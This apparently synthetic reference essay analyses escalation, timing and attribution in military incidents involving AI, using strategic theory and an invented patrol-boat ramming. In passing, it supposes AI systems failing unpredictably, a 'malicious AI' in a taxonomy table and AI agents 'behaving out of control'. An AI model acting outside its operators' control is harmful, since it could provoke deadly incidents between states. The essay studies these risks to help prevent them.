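# Controlling escalation timing and attribution in military and security incidents involving AI

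## Incidents involving AI and the terms used to describe them

An AI-involved incident is an event between states in which an AI system acted, advised or failed, and which one side could interpret as hostile. Rival states had dangerous encounters at sea, in the air and on computer networks long before AI, and strategists developed terms for them during the Cold War. AI complicates these encounters because the people responsible for a system may be unable to explain its behaviour when a rival government demands an explanation.

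One such incident nearly happened in 2026, when an American military intelligence analyst asked an AI chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship sailing in the Middle East during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship carried components for nuclear weapons. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to format the finding as a regular intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which summarises CNN's reporting, military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

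Governments have begun to treat incidents involving AI as a separate category. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to establish a communication channel for them. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text refers to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". The Arabic-language news site Arab48 noted in *Washington and Beijing open a channel for "super intelligence" incidents* (2026) that the White House did not specify which events would qualify. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* lists shared definitions as the first task for a standing forum between the two countries. Before the channel was agreed, American and Chinese experts who have met unofficially since 2019 had decided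 to write parallel glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American half, is meant to let each team know precisely what the other means.

### What separates an incident from a war, an accident or a crime

In September 2026, *The first USV duel* (Cazalet, 2026) described a fight between a Ukrainian and a Russian uncrewed boat in the Black Sea. Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so neither government had to work out whether the other meant harm. An incident happens below the level of war, and most incidents stay there. Few wars have begun without a decision by political leaders, according to *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, although provocative incidents can escalate a crisis.

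Unlike an incident, an ordinary accident does not involve a rival state. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports on American safety investigators' study of a collision on Lake Erie between a pleasure boat and an uncrewed research vessel belonging to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. The investigators found that the research vessel was hard to detect and that its operators had not monitored it properly. That collision is a matter for regulators, but the same collision between a Chinese research vessel and a Philippine fishing boat in the South China Sea would quickly become an incident.

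Crime is harder to separate from military and security incidents. A gang that uses AI to rob a foreign bank commits a crime, and police can deal with it. If the victim's government suspects that another state hired or sheltered the gang, the robbery is also a security incident. The US-China channel may have to handle such cases. Before the summit, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, named cyberattacks by non-state groups and AI agents behaving out of control among the risks that the two sides had discussed.

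The word "could" in the definition is therefore important, because an event qualifies based on how a rival might reasonably see it. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, observes in his reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that outsiders find it extremely difficult to tell a drone or satellite that runs AI software from one that does not. The injured state may not know that AI was involved, or may suspect AI when the cause was human error, such as a tired helmsman's mistake.

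### Where AI can sit

The chatbot in the case of the Chinese ship was used for analysis, the work of turning raw information into something a commander can act on. In a 2025 paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, sort such tools into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen next, and those that recommend a course of action. They argue that even a purely descriptive tool can steer a commander towards an escalatory conclusion through the way it presents information. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without scrutiny. Armed forces already use AI for analysis on a large scale. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) cites as examples Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which help to select targets, and the MetaConstellation platform of the American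 company Palantir. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that when such systems go wrong, they may mistake civilians for military targets or recommend steps that lead to unintended escalation.

AI can also steer a vehicle or fire a weapon. Press reports often blur the terms "uncrewed" and "autonomous". An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard, but someone ashore may be driving it by radio, as is mostly the case with Ukraine's sea drones. An autonomous boat chooses its own course. The US Navy wants fleets of autonomous boats, and uncrewed boats in general are entering service quickly. *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Navy unit drove an explosive-laden drone boat into a retired warship during an exercise, days after American forces had used another type in combat for the first time, at the Iranian port of Bandar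 Abbas. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports that a medium-sized uncrewed vessel had left on its first deployment by late October.

Unlike these weapons, automatic defences respond only to something coming towards them. Software detects an incoming missile or aircraft, classifies it and may fire, because a crew would take too long. It can miss a real threat or identify one that does not exist. The second mistake matters more for incidents, since the supposed threat may be another country's airliner or patrol aircraft.

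On computer networks, the equivalent of the autonomous boat is a cyber agent, an AI program that carries out the many steps of an intrusion with little supervision. SIPRI notes, for example, that some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a state might respond to an AI-assisted attack on one of them as if the attacker were targeting its nuclear deterrent.

Forged media is AI-generated speech, video or text that imitates a real person. A forgery, such as a recording of an admiral giving an order to fire, can start an incident on its own. Kahl is more concerned about forgeries inside the channels that governments use to calm a crisis. He suggests that Washington and Beijing promise never to simulate each other's communications with AI and agree in advance on ways to verify a voice or text.

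### An invented case

The following case is invented, and it recurs in the later sections with a different question each time.

At night, in waters that both State A and State B claim, State A's uncrewed, self-steering patrol boat rams a State B coastguard launch. The launch sinks and three people die. For forty minutes, State A's own headquarters cannot say whether the boat malfunctioned, someone broke into its controls, or someone gave an order.

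In a US Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and a second hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain overboard. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters investigation, quotes no official explanation for either event. A person with direct knowledge attributed both to a mixture of software failure and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The causes of an incident may therefore not fit neatly into "fault" or "order", even when the operator's own engineers are on hand.

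### Sisson's four phases

Melanie Sisson, a Brookings researcher who takes part in the unofficial US-China talks, divides what she calls an "AI-powered military crisis" into stages of initiation, action, effect and response.

Initiation is the source of the incident, either a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI-enabled system in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or not. Sisson lists three general types of technical failure and four of government use. The table applies each to the patrol boat.

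| Source of the crisis in Sisson's model | What it could mean for State A's patrol boat |
|---|---|
| Technical failure: an identifiable error in the AI model | The steering software misjudges the launch's speed, and engineers can reproduce the mistake |
| Technical failure: an unidentifiable error (a "black box" problem or a malicious AI) | The boat turns towards the launch, and nobody can reconstruct why |
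| Technical failure: unintentional distortion of a signal by nature | A solar storm shifts the boat's satellite position |
| Government use: intentional disruption | State A uses the boat to jam the launch's radar, and the two collide |
| Government use: intentional destruction | A commander with the authority to do so orders the ramming |
| Government use: accidental or unauthorised disruption | The boat's jammer switches on by mistake and blinds the launch |
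| Government use: accidental or unauthorised destruction | A junior officer orders the ramming without permission |

Action is what the machine visibly does. Other states see both technical failures and government decisions as actions by a military platform. State B's surviving witnesses would describe the same ramming whichever row of the table was true. Effect covers the harm, including dead or injured civilians, wrecked infrastructure, lost military equipment, and damage to nature. In the response phase, the injured state may limit the damage at home, fight the force it holds responsible, or retaliate. If it sends AI-enabled systems of its own, each one could fail or provoke another state, so the response can start another crisis.

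The seven types do not cover every incident. A private hacking group that seized the patrol boat would be neither a technical failure nor a government use. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the same talks, suggests sorting incidents by whether they begin with a government decision, an intervention by a non-state actor, or a flaw inherent in the technology, which would cover this case. The model also does not establish which sources governments should tackle first. The usual method multiplies the probability of an event by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. Sisson suggests counting the scenarios that people can foresee or starting with the systems closest to military use, but concedes that there is no basis for trusting any of these methods above the others. Sun would begin with mature systems while monitoring new ones that might suddenly enter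 service.

His larger objection is political. He argues that crises seldom come from a machine failure alone, but from several parties misreading one another or acting in bad faith. Even the most refined taxonomy will not keep the peace without political trust, strategic stability and legal norms. In the patrol-boat case, an apology and a joint inquiry would probably follow if A and B were allies. Because they dispute the waters, B will suspect a territorial grab before anyone has checked the boat's logs.

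Sisson accepts that her model does not place events in their political setting. She replies that she meant it as a simplified scaffold for discussion, to be useful rather than predictive. Sun is probably right about what decides the outcome. But he also proposes detailed logs of AI errors and crisis channels for distinguishing a genuine malfunction from a hostile act, and both require categories like Sisson's. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship supports both Sun's argument and Sisson's. A war over Iran made a false report about nuclear components easy to believe, and a technical check of the report's origin stopped the operation.

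### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. This definition follows *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, the American research organisation. The study ties escalation to thresholds, which are lines whose crossing a state treats as a change in the kind of conflict it is in. Some thresholds, such as the first use of nuclear weapons, are clear to nearly everyone, while others exist for only one side. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target purely because they suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation.

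Deliberate escalation is escalation that a state intends. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is a standard example. Germany knew it was crossing a threshold and hoped to cripple the British war economy. The gamble failed, since Britain fought on and the United States entered the war sooner than Germany had expected.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its rival. In late 1950, American-led United Nations forces drove north through Korea. Washington considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, while Beijing believed its warnings had been clear. Chinese troops then entered Korea and reversed the advance. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the threshold for intervention was the 38th parallel, far south of the Yalu River on the Chinese border, whose approach historians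 had long assumed was the provocation. This would mean that the advancing side crossed the threshold well before it saw any danger.

Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

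The distinction matters because each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. A government can try to deter a rival from escalating on purpose, but threats do not prevent inadvertent escalation, because the rival must first learn that it would be crossing a line. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, clear orders and well-trained crews. Whether these remedies can keep a conflict limited is disputed. RAND's analysts warn that they can also work against each other, since forces on high alert may deter an attack but make an accident more likely.

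Real events often combine different kinds of escalation. In 1940 an accident led to a deliberate reply. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship, they would have acted deliberately, but because of a false report, a combination that the RAND study places close to accidental escalation. Miscalculation is the wider term for a choice based on a false belief about the facts, the rival's intentions or its likely response.

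An order from the top for the patrol boat to ram would be deliberate escalation, and a steering fault would be accidental. Escalation would be inadvertent if State A sent the boat on close passes only to show its flag, not knowing that State B had told its crews to hold their course against any uncrewed vessel. Those passes would fall under intentional use in Sisson's table, which separates intended acts from accidental ones but has no category for an intended act with an unforeseen meaning, so the two schemes are best used together.

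### Humans in, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system senses something, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can stop the system. With a human out of the loop, no person is involved at the time, although people designed and deployed the system.

State A's boat was steering itself, so no human was in the loop for steering, but an officer ashore may have been watching its track and able to stop it. Human control can also differ by function within one machine. For example, a boat might choose its own course but need a person's approval to fire a gun. That approval requirement would not cover a ramming, because the boat attacks by steering.

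Sun wants the degree of human control to depend on the task. He would insist on a human in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. He would let some surveillance and supply systems move gradually towards running alone, provided that people can trace afterwards what the systems did. He adds that in many systems with a human nominally in or on the loop, that person does little more than give formal approval.

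## Whether escalation can be kept limited

Since the 1950s, strategists have disagreed about whether rival states can clash without losing control of how far the violence goes. Nuclear weapons made the question urgent because two governments that had them could not survive an unlimited war, yet could not expect to avoid every confrontation. The main theories predate military AI, but scholars who write about AI still build on them.

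### Kahn's ladder

The American strategist Herman Kahn gave the best-known account of controlled escalation in *On Escalation* (1965). The book arranges the ways two states can threaten and hurt each other as a ladder of 44 rungs in seven groups. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), the ladder runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, through six thresholds to "spasm war", in which a state fires its entire arsenal. The lowest three rungs, according to Prospect, are diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations.

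Kahn meant his escalation ladder as a list of options, not a sequence that states had to follow. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) quotes his remark that no path from a minor crisis to all-out war is inevitable. In a typical crisis, Kahn reasoned, either side could win by making a greater effort, provided the other did not match it. Each side holds back mainly because it fears that its rival will overreact, and less because of the burden of the next step itself.

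Kahn had earlier been less hopeful, and his *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) treated escalation as probably uncontrollable. Two years later the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba and then backed away. According to Prospect, this suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step. Kahn noticed a similar change when he asked lecture audiences how the president would respond if a Soviet strike destroyed New York. In 1960, by his account, most people would have expected a massive counterattack without further communication. By 1965 the overwhelming majority wanted the president to get on the hot line to Moscow. Kahn thought that years of public discussion, some of it in fiction, had taught people that control was possible.

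### Schelling on thresholds and chance

Enemies in an escalating conflict can seldom negotiate its limits openly, so each has to guess what the other will accept. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argues that their guesses tend to meet at limits that stand out from the alternatives. Britain and Germany never used poison gas against each other's forces in the Second World War. Using none was a clearer limit than using some, which would have left open how much was acceptable, where and against whom. In Korea, rivers, coasts and the 38th parallel offered obvious places to halt, and the United States used no nuclear weapons, a limit far easier to recognise than one on their size would have been.

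In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling calls such lines "conspicuous stopping places". They depend on what people believe. If everyone expects the first nuclear explosion to make a war far more dangerous, they will hesitate to cause it. If it happens anyway, the same expectation could speed up the escalation they fear.

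Schelling also saw a use for imperfect control. A government can hardly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because its rival knows the war would destroy both of them. But it can take steps that make war somewhat more likely whether or not anyone chooses it, and leave the rival to end the danger by giving way. He calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance" and illustrates it with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, nobody believes it, but starting to rock the boat is alarming because it might tip over.

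The risk has to be real, and it accumulates. Schelling's example is a 1 per cent risk of disaster for each week the rival holds out. If the weeks are independent, the chance of disaster within n weeks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is nearly 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year. The tactic therefore suits only demands that the rival can meet quickly. A roundtable published by RJISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, points out that the tactic also assumes leaders can lose control of events. If nearly all wars follow from political decisions, as *Wars Are Not Accidents* holds, a rival has less reason to fear that a crisis will get out of control.

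An autonomous weapon would suit this strategy well. Schelling imagines an ideal device, a box with a roulette wheel inside that might start a war on any given day and that its owner cannot switch off. The more automatic the box, he adds, the less reason a rival has to test its owner's nerve. A government could get a weaker version of this effect by sending self-steering boats into disputed waters, knowing that their software sometimes behaves unpredictably. After the ramming, State B has to consider that State A may have done this. State A could truthfully deny that anyone ordered the collision even if it had deliberately accepted the risk of one. Such a case falls between deliberate and accidental escalation.

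### Jervis's spiral and Posen's ordinary operations

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, described how a conflict can grow between states that would both prefer to avoid it. A state that arms for its own protection makes its neighbours less safe, and they often cannot tell whether its weapons are meant for defence or attack. The neighbours arm in reply, and the first state takes this as proof of hostility and arms further. James Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, quotes Jervis's view that "the fear of being exploited" drives this security dilemma most strongly.

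Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast this spiral model with the deterrence model. In both, a state wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply. In the spiral model the state threatens a rival that needed reassurance, while in the deterrence model it makes concessions to an aggressor who takes them as weakness. A government may not know which situation it is in during an incident, and a show of force that would stop an aggressor could frighten a nervous rival into escalating.

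Barry Posen, another American political scientist, applied this reasoning to the conduct of war in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). He was concerned with ordinary military operations that threaten a rival's nuclear forces despite having no nuclear purpose. An air force attacks radars so that its bombers can get through, and a navy hunts submarines to protect its convoys. Some of those radars may also warn the rival of a nuclear attack, and some of those submarines may carry its nuclear missiles. As its means of retaliation shrink, the rival comes under pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. Johnson lists three causes in Posen's account: the security dilemma, military doctrines that favour attack, and the "fog of war", the confusion and missing information of combat.

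### Four premises

The argument that governments can control escalation rests on four premises:

1. Both sides recognise the same thresholds.
2. Leaders know what their own forces are doing.
3. The rival can read a step as limited.
4. There is time to choose.

If all four conditions hold, each side can see the next line, keep its forces short of it and expect the other to understand why it has stopped. The argument also depends on leaders preferring a limited loss to a general war and acting on that preference under strain. Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticises the Cold War literature, and Kahn in particular, for relying on rational choice, which might be rare once somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

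States often discover a threshold only after they have crossed it, as the United Nations forces did in Korea. Kahn thought the line between using and not using nuclear weapons was an exception, because no other line in war was so clear or easy to understand. But he expected two or three uses of nuclear weapons to weaken it, and he warned that states can seldom restore a custom after breaking it.

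Johnson argues that AI is adding new rungs to the escalation ladder below the nuclear threshold, and that rivals may misjudge which rung the other side is on. Chinese analysts worry acutely that cyberattacks could disable their country's nuclear command systems, while Russian strategists tend to treat information warfare as a continuation of peacetime politics. An AI-assisted intrusion could therefore seem grave in Beijing but routine in Moscow. A ban on AI would make a poor threshold because a rival could break it unnoticed. "No gas" worked because troops would have noticed gas, but autonomy gives no such sign, as Michael Horowitz (2026) also points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

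Schelling doubted that leaders fully control even their own side. A decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room and which studies the staff have finished. An official acting on delegated authority may not choose what the president or cabinet would have. With AI, governments also delegate to software, as State A did with its patrol boat. Horowitz notes that algorithms tend to fail in situations unlike those in their training data. An early-warning system would be especially prone to such failures, because developers have no large record of real nuclear attacks and would have to train it on simulated ones.

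Horowitz also gives counterarguments. Armed forces want their weapons to work, test them strictly, and have strong reasons to keep control of anything that can cause mass destruction. Tired, angry or badly trained people also make fatal mistakes, and an algorithm might make fewer. His argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons, over which leaders guard their authority closely, but less so for a patrol boat, which a navy might buy because it needs little attention.

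The most serious objections are to the premise that a rival can recognise a step as limited, since Jervis and Posen both describe limited or defensive steps that look like something worse. Schelling thought a reply was easiest to understand if it stayed in the same place and the same "currency" as the provocation. In August 1964, after reported North Vietnamese attacks on American ships in the Tonkin Gulf, President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes and told the public that the response would be "limited and fitting". All but one of the 33 senators on the two committees concerned approved, but Schelling pointed out that the enemy's judgement mattered most. Within a year American ground troops were fighting in Vietnam.

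According to James Johnson, AI makes escalation harder to limit by helping conventional forces find nuclear weapons. Software that combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors could track a state's submarines or the trucks that carry its nuclear missiles. China's nuclear and conventional missile forces are intermingled, so an American strike on a conventional command centre could look like the start of an attack on China's nuclear deterrent.

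Horowitz doubts that such tracking would work well enough to disarm anyone. An attacker that had located every missile truck would still have to pass the positions to its weapons and wait for them to arrive, by which time the trucks would have moved. Covering the sea would take enormous numbers of sensors, and signals travel poorly under water. These are good reasons to doubt the capability, but they will calm a crisis only if a rival's planners share them. Johnson argues that whether the United States can destroy a rival's nuclear forces matters less than whether the rival thinks it can. He reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures.

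Two sides that both want to keep a war limited may have little time to learn that they agree. Schelling feared that twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact could spoil some of the chances of limiting a nuclear war. AI could shorten decision time by speeding up the fighting, although Horowitz notes that detecting missile launches faster could also restore some of that time for leaders.

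There is little evidence to settle these disputes. Johnson's article is theoretical and tests none of its mechanisms. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports on games held in 2023 with 29 experienced players. Knowing how much AI the rival used made no significant difference to their opening moves. With so few players, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect.

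### Why the risks may fall with experience

Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that pessimists and optimists may each be right at different times. He divides a technology's life into three stages, based on how closely people's trust in it matches its performance.

In the first stage, people trust the machine too much. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid had not flagged and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. He also cites the American Patriot air-defence crews who fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 because of false confidence in their batteries' identification software. Horowitz considers this stage the most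 dangerous for relations between nuclear powers.

People then trust the technology too little, often after accidents. Union generals in the American Civil War kept using muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available, and the delay probably hurt their army in battle. With AI, officers might ignore a system that had correctly identified a false alarm. Eventually, as people gain knowledge and experience, their trust comes to match the technology's performance. This sequence is not guaranteed, since an early accident can turn an organisation against a technology altogether. Slightly too much distrust of systems that detect missile attacks may even be useful, because it guards against automation bias. Training can also help people judge a system accurately before they have years of experience with it.

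Experience will not make a frightened government cautious, however. Horowitz mainly argues that states take fewer risks with AI when they are confident in their second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has more reason to automate its response, even with unreliable software. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted to do this, and that a similar fear may explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. If AI surveillance undermined confidence in second-strike forces, it could therefore encourage the kind of automation he considers most dangerous.

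His model suits equipment that changes slowly. A navy that has learned the habits of one steering program may have to start again when the supplier replaces it, and AI developers replace their models often. A navy also learns little about a rival's machines from experience with its own, and State B needs to understand its rival's machines after the ramming. The case for falling risk is strongest for routine activities such as patrols, which produce thousands of hours of ordinary encounters. Nuclear crises are rare, so commanders would have to gain experience of AI in them almost entirely from exercises.

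### When nobody is aboard

Uncrewed vehicles may have created a new threshold. Many strategists think that losing a machine matters less than losing a crew, so a state can shoot down or lose a drone without either side treating it as the start of a war. The distinction between machines and people has the all-or-nothing quality that Schelling looked for in a limit. He gives a close parallel from the 1950s, when the United States helped French forces in Indochina with equipment but sent no people to fight. He argues that this limit was persuasive because a government that has committed some troops cannot easily convince anyone that it will send no more.

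On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4, a large surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. American forces prepared to strike three Iranian sites that night, but President Trump called the attack off. He wrote the next day that a general had told him to expect about 150 deaths, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. He had already told reporters that a pilot on board would have made a big difference. American officials said the United States went ahead with a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead.

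Iran seems to have recognised the same line. One of its commanders said that a crewed American aircraft with about 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone and that Iran had chosen to spare it. Even so, by Trump's account, the United States was ten minutes from killing many people in retaliation for the loss of a drone when he stopped the strike. He was also wary of a new war in the Middle East and might have held back for that reason alone.

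Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the idea more systematically in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He put national security professionals through crisis scenarios that were identical except that the rival shot down a crewed aircraft in some games and a drone in others. Unlike a single historical case, this comparison shows the effect of the crew. Players who had lost a drone responded with more restraint, and a separate survey experiment supported the result. Lin-Greenberg attributes the difference to both calculation and emotion, because a downed drone leaves no dead or captured crew to avenge and provokes less anger.

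The games are better evidence than the Iranian case, though players do not face grieving families or an election. The drones were also remotely piloted, so players knew that a person had been flying the lost aircraft, whereas an autonomous machine would leave more doubt about what it was doing.

Critics object that governments will take more risks if losing a drone matters less than losing a pilot. A government that would not send a pilot into contested airspace may send a drone, and its rival may be readier to fire at it. Iran's choice of a drone as its target fits this worry, since expecting a restrained response may have made it easier to shoot. Lin-Greenberg accepts that much earlier research links drones to a greater willingness to start conflicts, but his own finding concerns what happens after a loss.

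Uncrewed patrols may make each incident less likely to escalate but also cause more incidents, so their net effect depends on the size of each change. Suppose that crewed patrols produce four serious incidents a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to fighting. The expected number of escalations is 4 × 0.05, or 0.2 a year. If uncrewed patrols cut the chance to 1 per cent but produce thirty incidents, the expected number rises to 30 × 0.01, or 0.3. With these invented numbers, uncrewed patrols are safer only if they cause fewer than twenty incidents a year. Nobody has measured the real rates, so the wargames cannot show whether replacing crews with machines makes war less likely overall.

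The threshold would also fail for uncrewed machines that serve nuclear forces, such as the satellites SIPRI discusses, because Posen's argument applies to them whether or not anybody dies.

### If the launch had been uncrewed too

In the invented case, State A's patrol boat had nobody aboard, but it sank a launch and killed three people from State B. The uncrewed threshold therefore does little to calm State B. It would matter more if State B rammed and sank the patrol boat in reply, since State A could more easily tolerate a loss that killed nobody.

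If the launch had also been uncrewed, State B would have lost only a vessel. Its government could wait out the forty minutes under less public pressure, and Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that its response would be milder. It might protest and demand compensation. If it wanted to retaliate, it could sink one of State A's uncrewed boats, a response in kind that State A would probably understand.

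The dispute over the waters would remain, and both governments would have learned that they could ram each other's uncrewed boats with few consequences. Each might send more boats and accept more collisions, until the side that could build them faster controlled the area. The other side would then have to give up its claim or send a crewed ship. That ship would be sailing at night among boats that had spent months ramming each other, and their software might fail to detect that it had a crew.

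## Timing: how fast incidents move and how they can be slowed

An incident involves three time scales. The first is how quickly each side's weapons, sensors and software act and react to one another. The second is decision time, the interval leaders have between learning of an event and having to choose a response. The third is how long a government needs to form a position it can defend, which means collecting evidence, consulting ministries and allies, and agreeing on what to tell the public.

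In the patrol-boat case, the ramming takes a few seconds. State B's prime minister may hear of it within a quarter of an hour, when a coastguard commander asks permission to fire on the next uncrewed boat that comes close. State A's headquarters takes forty minutes to identify a cause, and an account that both governments accept could take months. State B's leaders may therefore have to decide before State A's government has worked out its own position. AI can speed up one of these stages without changing the others, so general statements about war at "machine speed" are hard to assess.

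### Whether AI shortens decision time

The argument that AI leaves leaders less time starts from the speed of machines, for which the evidence is good. Saima Afzal, a researcher on South Asian security, writes in Asia Times that AI helped American and Israeli planners strike thousands of targets within days during the war with Iran, which would have taken months in earlier campaigns. She adds that Indian officials have acknowledged using a data-driven targeting system against Pakistan in 2025. The system combined live data from drones, radars and satellites with twenty years of collected intelligence.

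It is less certain that faster targeting gives leaders less time to decide. AI leaves a missile's flight time unchanged but shortens the preparation before launch, when a rival might notice what is coming or a message might still get through. Afzal (2026), in *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia*, argues that this happened in the 2025 crisis, when quick detection of activity set off faster alerts. She gives no date or duration for the episode, so her account does not show how much time the leaders lost.

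The argument also holds only if leaders must respond within the time that remains. According to SIPRI, whether they must depends on how a state keeps its nuclear forces. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes of a warning, so losing a few minutes matters a great deal to them. France has no policy of launching that quickly, and China and India typically store their warheads apart from the launchers in peacetime, which allows more time to discover a false alarm. Below the nuclear level, State B can physically wait until morning to answer a ramming, although its leaders may feel that they must respond sooner.

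Finally, the argument assumes that nothing makes up for the lost time, which is its weakest premise. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from CNAS, a Washington research organisation, acknowledges that AI could reduce miscalculation by making military power easier to judge. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that crises will speed up, but that early-warning and communication tools could offset or even reverse the damage if governments deploy them in time.

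Suppose, hypothetically, that a missile will land fifteen minutes after launch and analysts need nine minutes to confirm the warning, which leaves leaders six minutes to decide. Software that cut confirmation to three minutes would give them twelve. They gain that time only if they trust the software enough not to repeat the check by hand, and if their staff do not press for an answer as soon as the assessment is ready.

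Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, doubts that better intelligence would calm nuclear rivals. He thinks both sides would need equal access to it, confidence in its accuracy, and benign intentions. These conditions seem too strict for intelligence that helps a state catch false alarms, because six more minutes to discover a mistake also makes the state's rival safer, even if the rival has no such tool. They are more persuasive for intelligence that also helps a state attack.

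Competition could take away any time that leaders gain. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, even bad ones. CNAS warns that such pressure could lead armed forces to take people out of the loop against their own preference. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that delegating decisions to machines might make them more rational, but it cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launches. A rational decision based on a false report would still be wrong, and people would have less chance to catch the error.

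The claim is therefore strongest for nuclear forces on high alert and for automatic defences that face each other directly. It is much weaker for the political decisions that follow an incident like the ramming.

### A model of two automatic defences

Suppose that two states' border defence systems each respond to the other side's last act at a fixed multiple of its intensity. State B's system multiplies by 1.3 and State A's by 1.2. If State A's first act has an intensity of 1, State B responds with 1.3 and State A then responds with 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56. Every full round multiplies the intensity by 1.56, so after n rounds it is 1.56ⁿ. The table compares this with a pair of systems that each respond at 0.8 times the intensity of the last act.

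| Full rounds | Multipliers 1.3 and 1.2 | Multipliers 0.8 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 3.80 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 5.92 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 9.24 | 0.11 |

Suppose State A answers each action at 1.2 times its intensity and State B answers at 1.3 times. Neither multiplier looks reckless to the officer who sets it, yet after five rounds in which each state responds once, the intensity has risen about ninefold. The exchange grows when the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, so one state can calm the exchange alone. If State B keeps its multiplier at 1.3, State A needs one below 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.77.

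Speed determines how many rounds take place before a person can intervene, though it does not appear in the formula. If a round takes a day and officials need two days to agree on a halt, they stop the exchange at about 2.4. If a round takes ten seconds, five rounds take less than a minute.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which armed forces program their "red lines" into vast fleets of drones. Each automatic response crosses the rival's next red line until the war is global. The scenario is imagined, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely it is.

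The model sets no limit on weapons, so forty rounds would multiply the intensity more than fifty million times, which no arsenal could supply. It also keeps each side's rules fixed, whereas real commanders change theirs when they see the results. It leaves out false alarms, though a system that answered an attack that never happened would start the same sequence. It ignores the disadvantage a halt creates for the side that has just taken the larger blow. Most seriously, it assumes that both sides measure intensity in the same way, but a reply that one government considers equal may seem to the other like a multiplier of 2.

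### The 2010 flash crash

Stock markets have already seen a fast interaction between machines that nobody wanted. On 6 May 2010 the main American share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to the US market regulators' report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (SEC).

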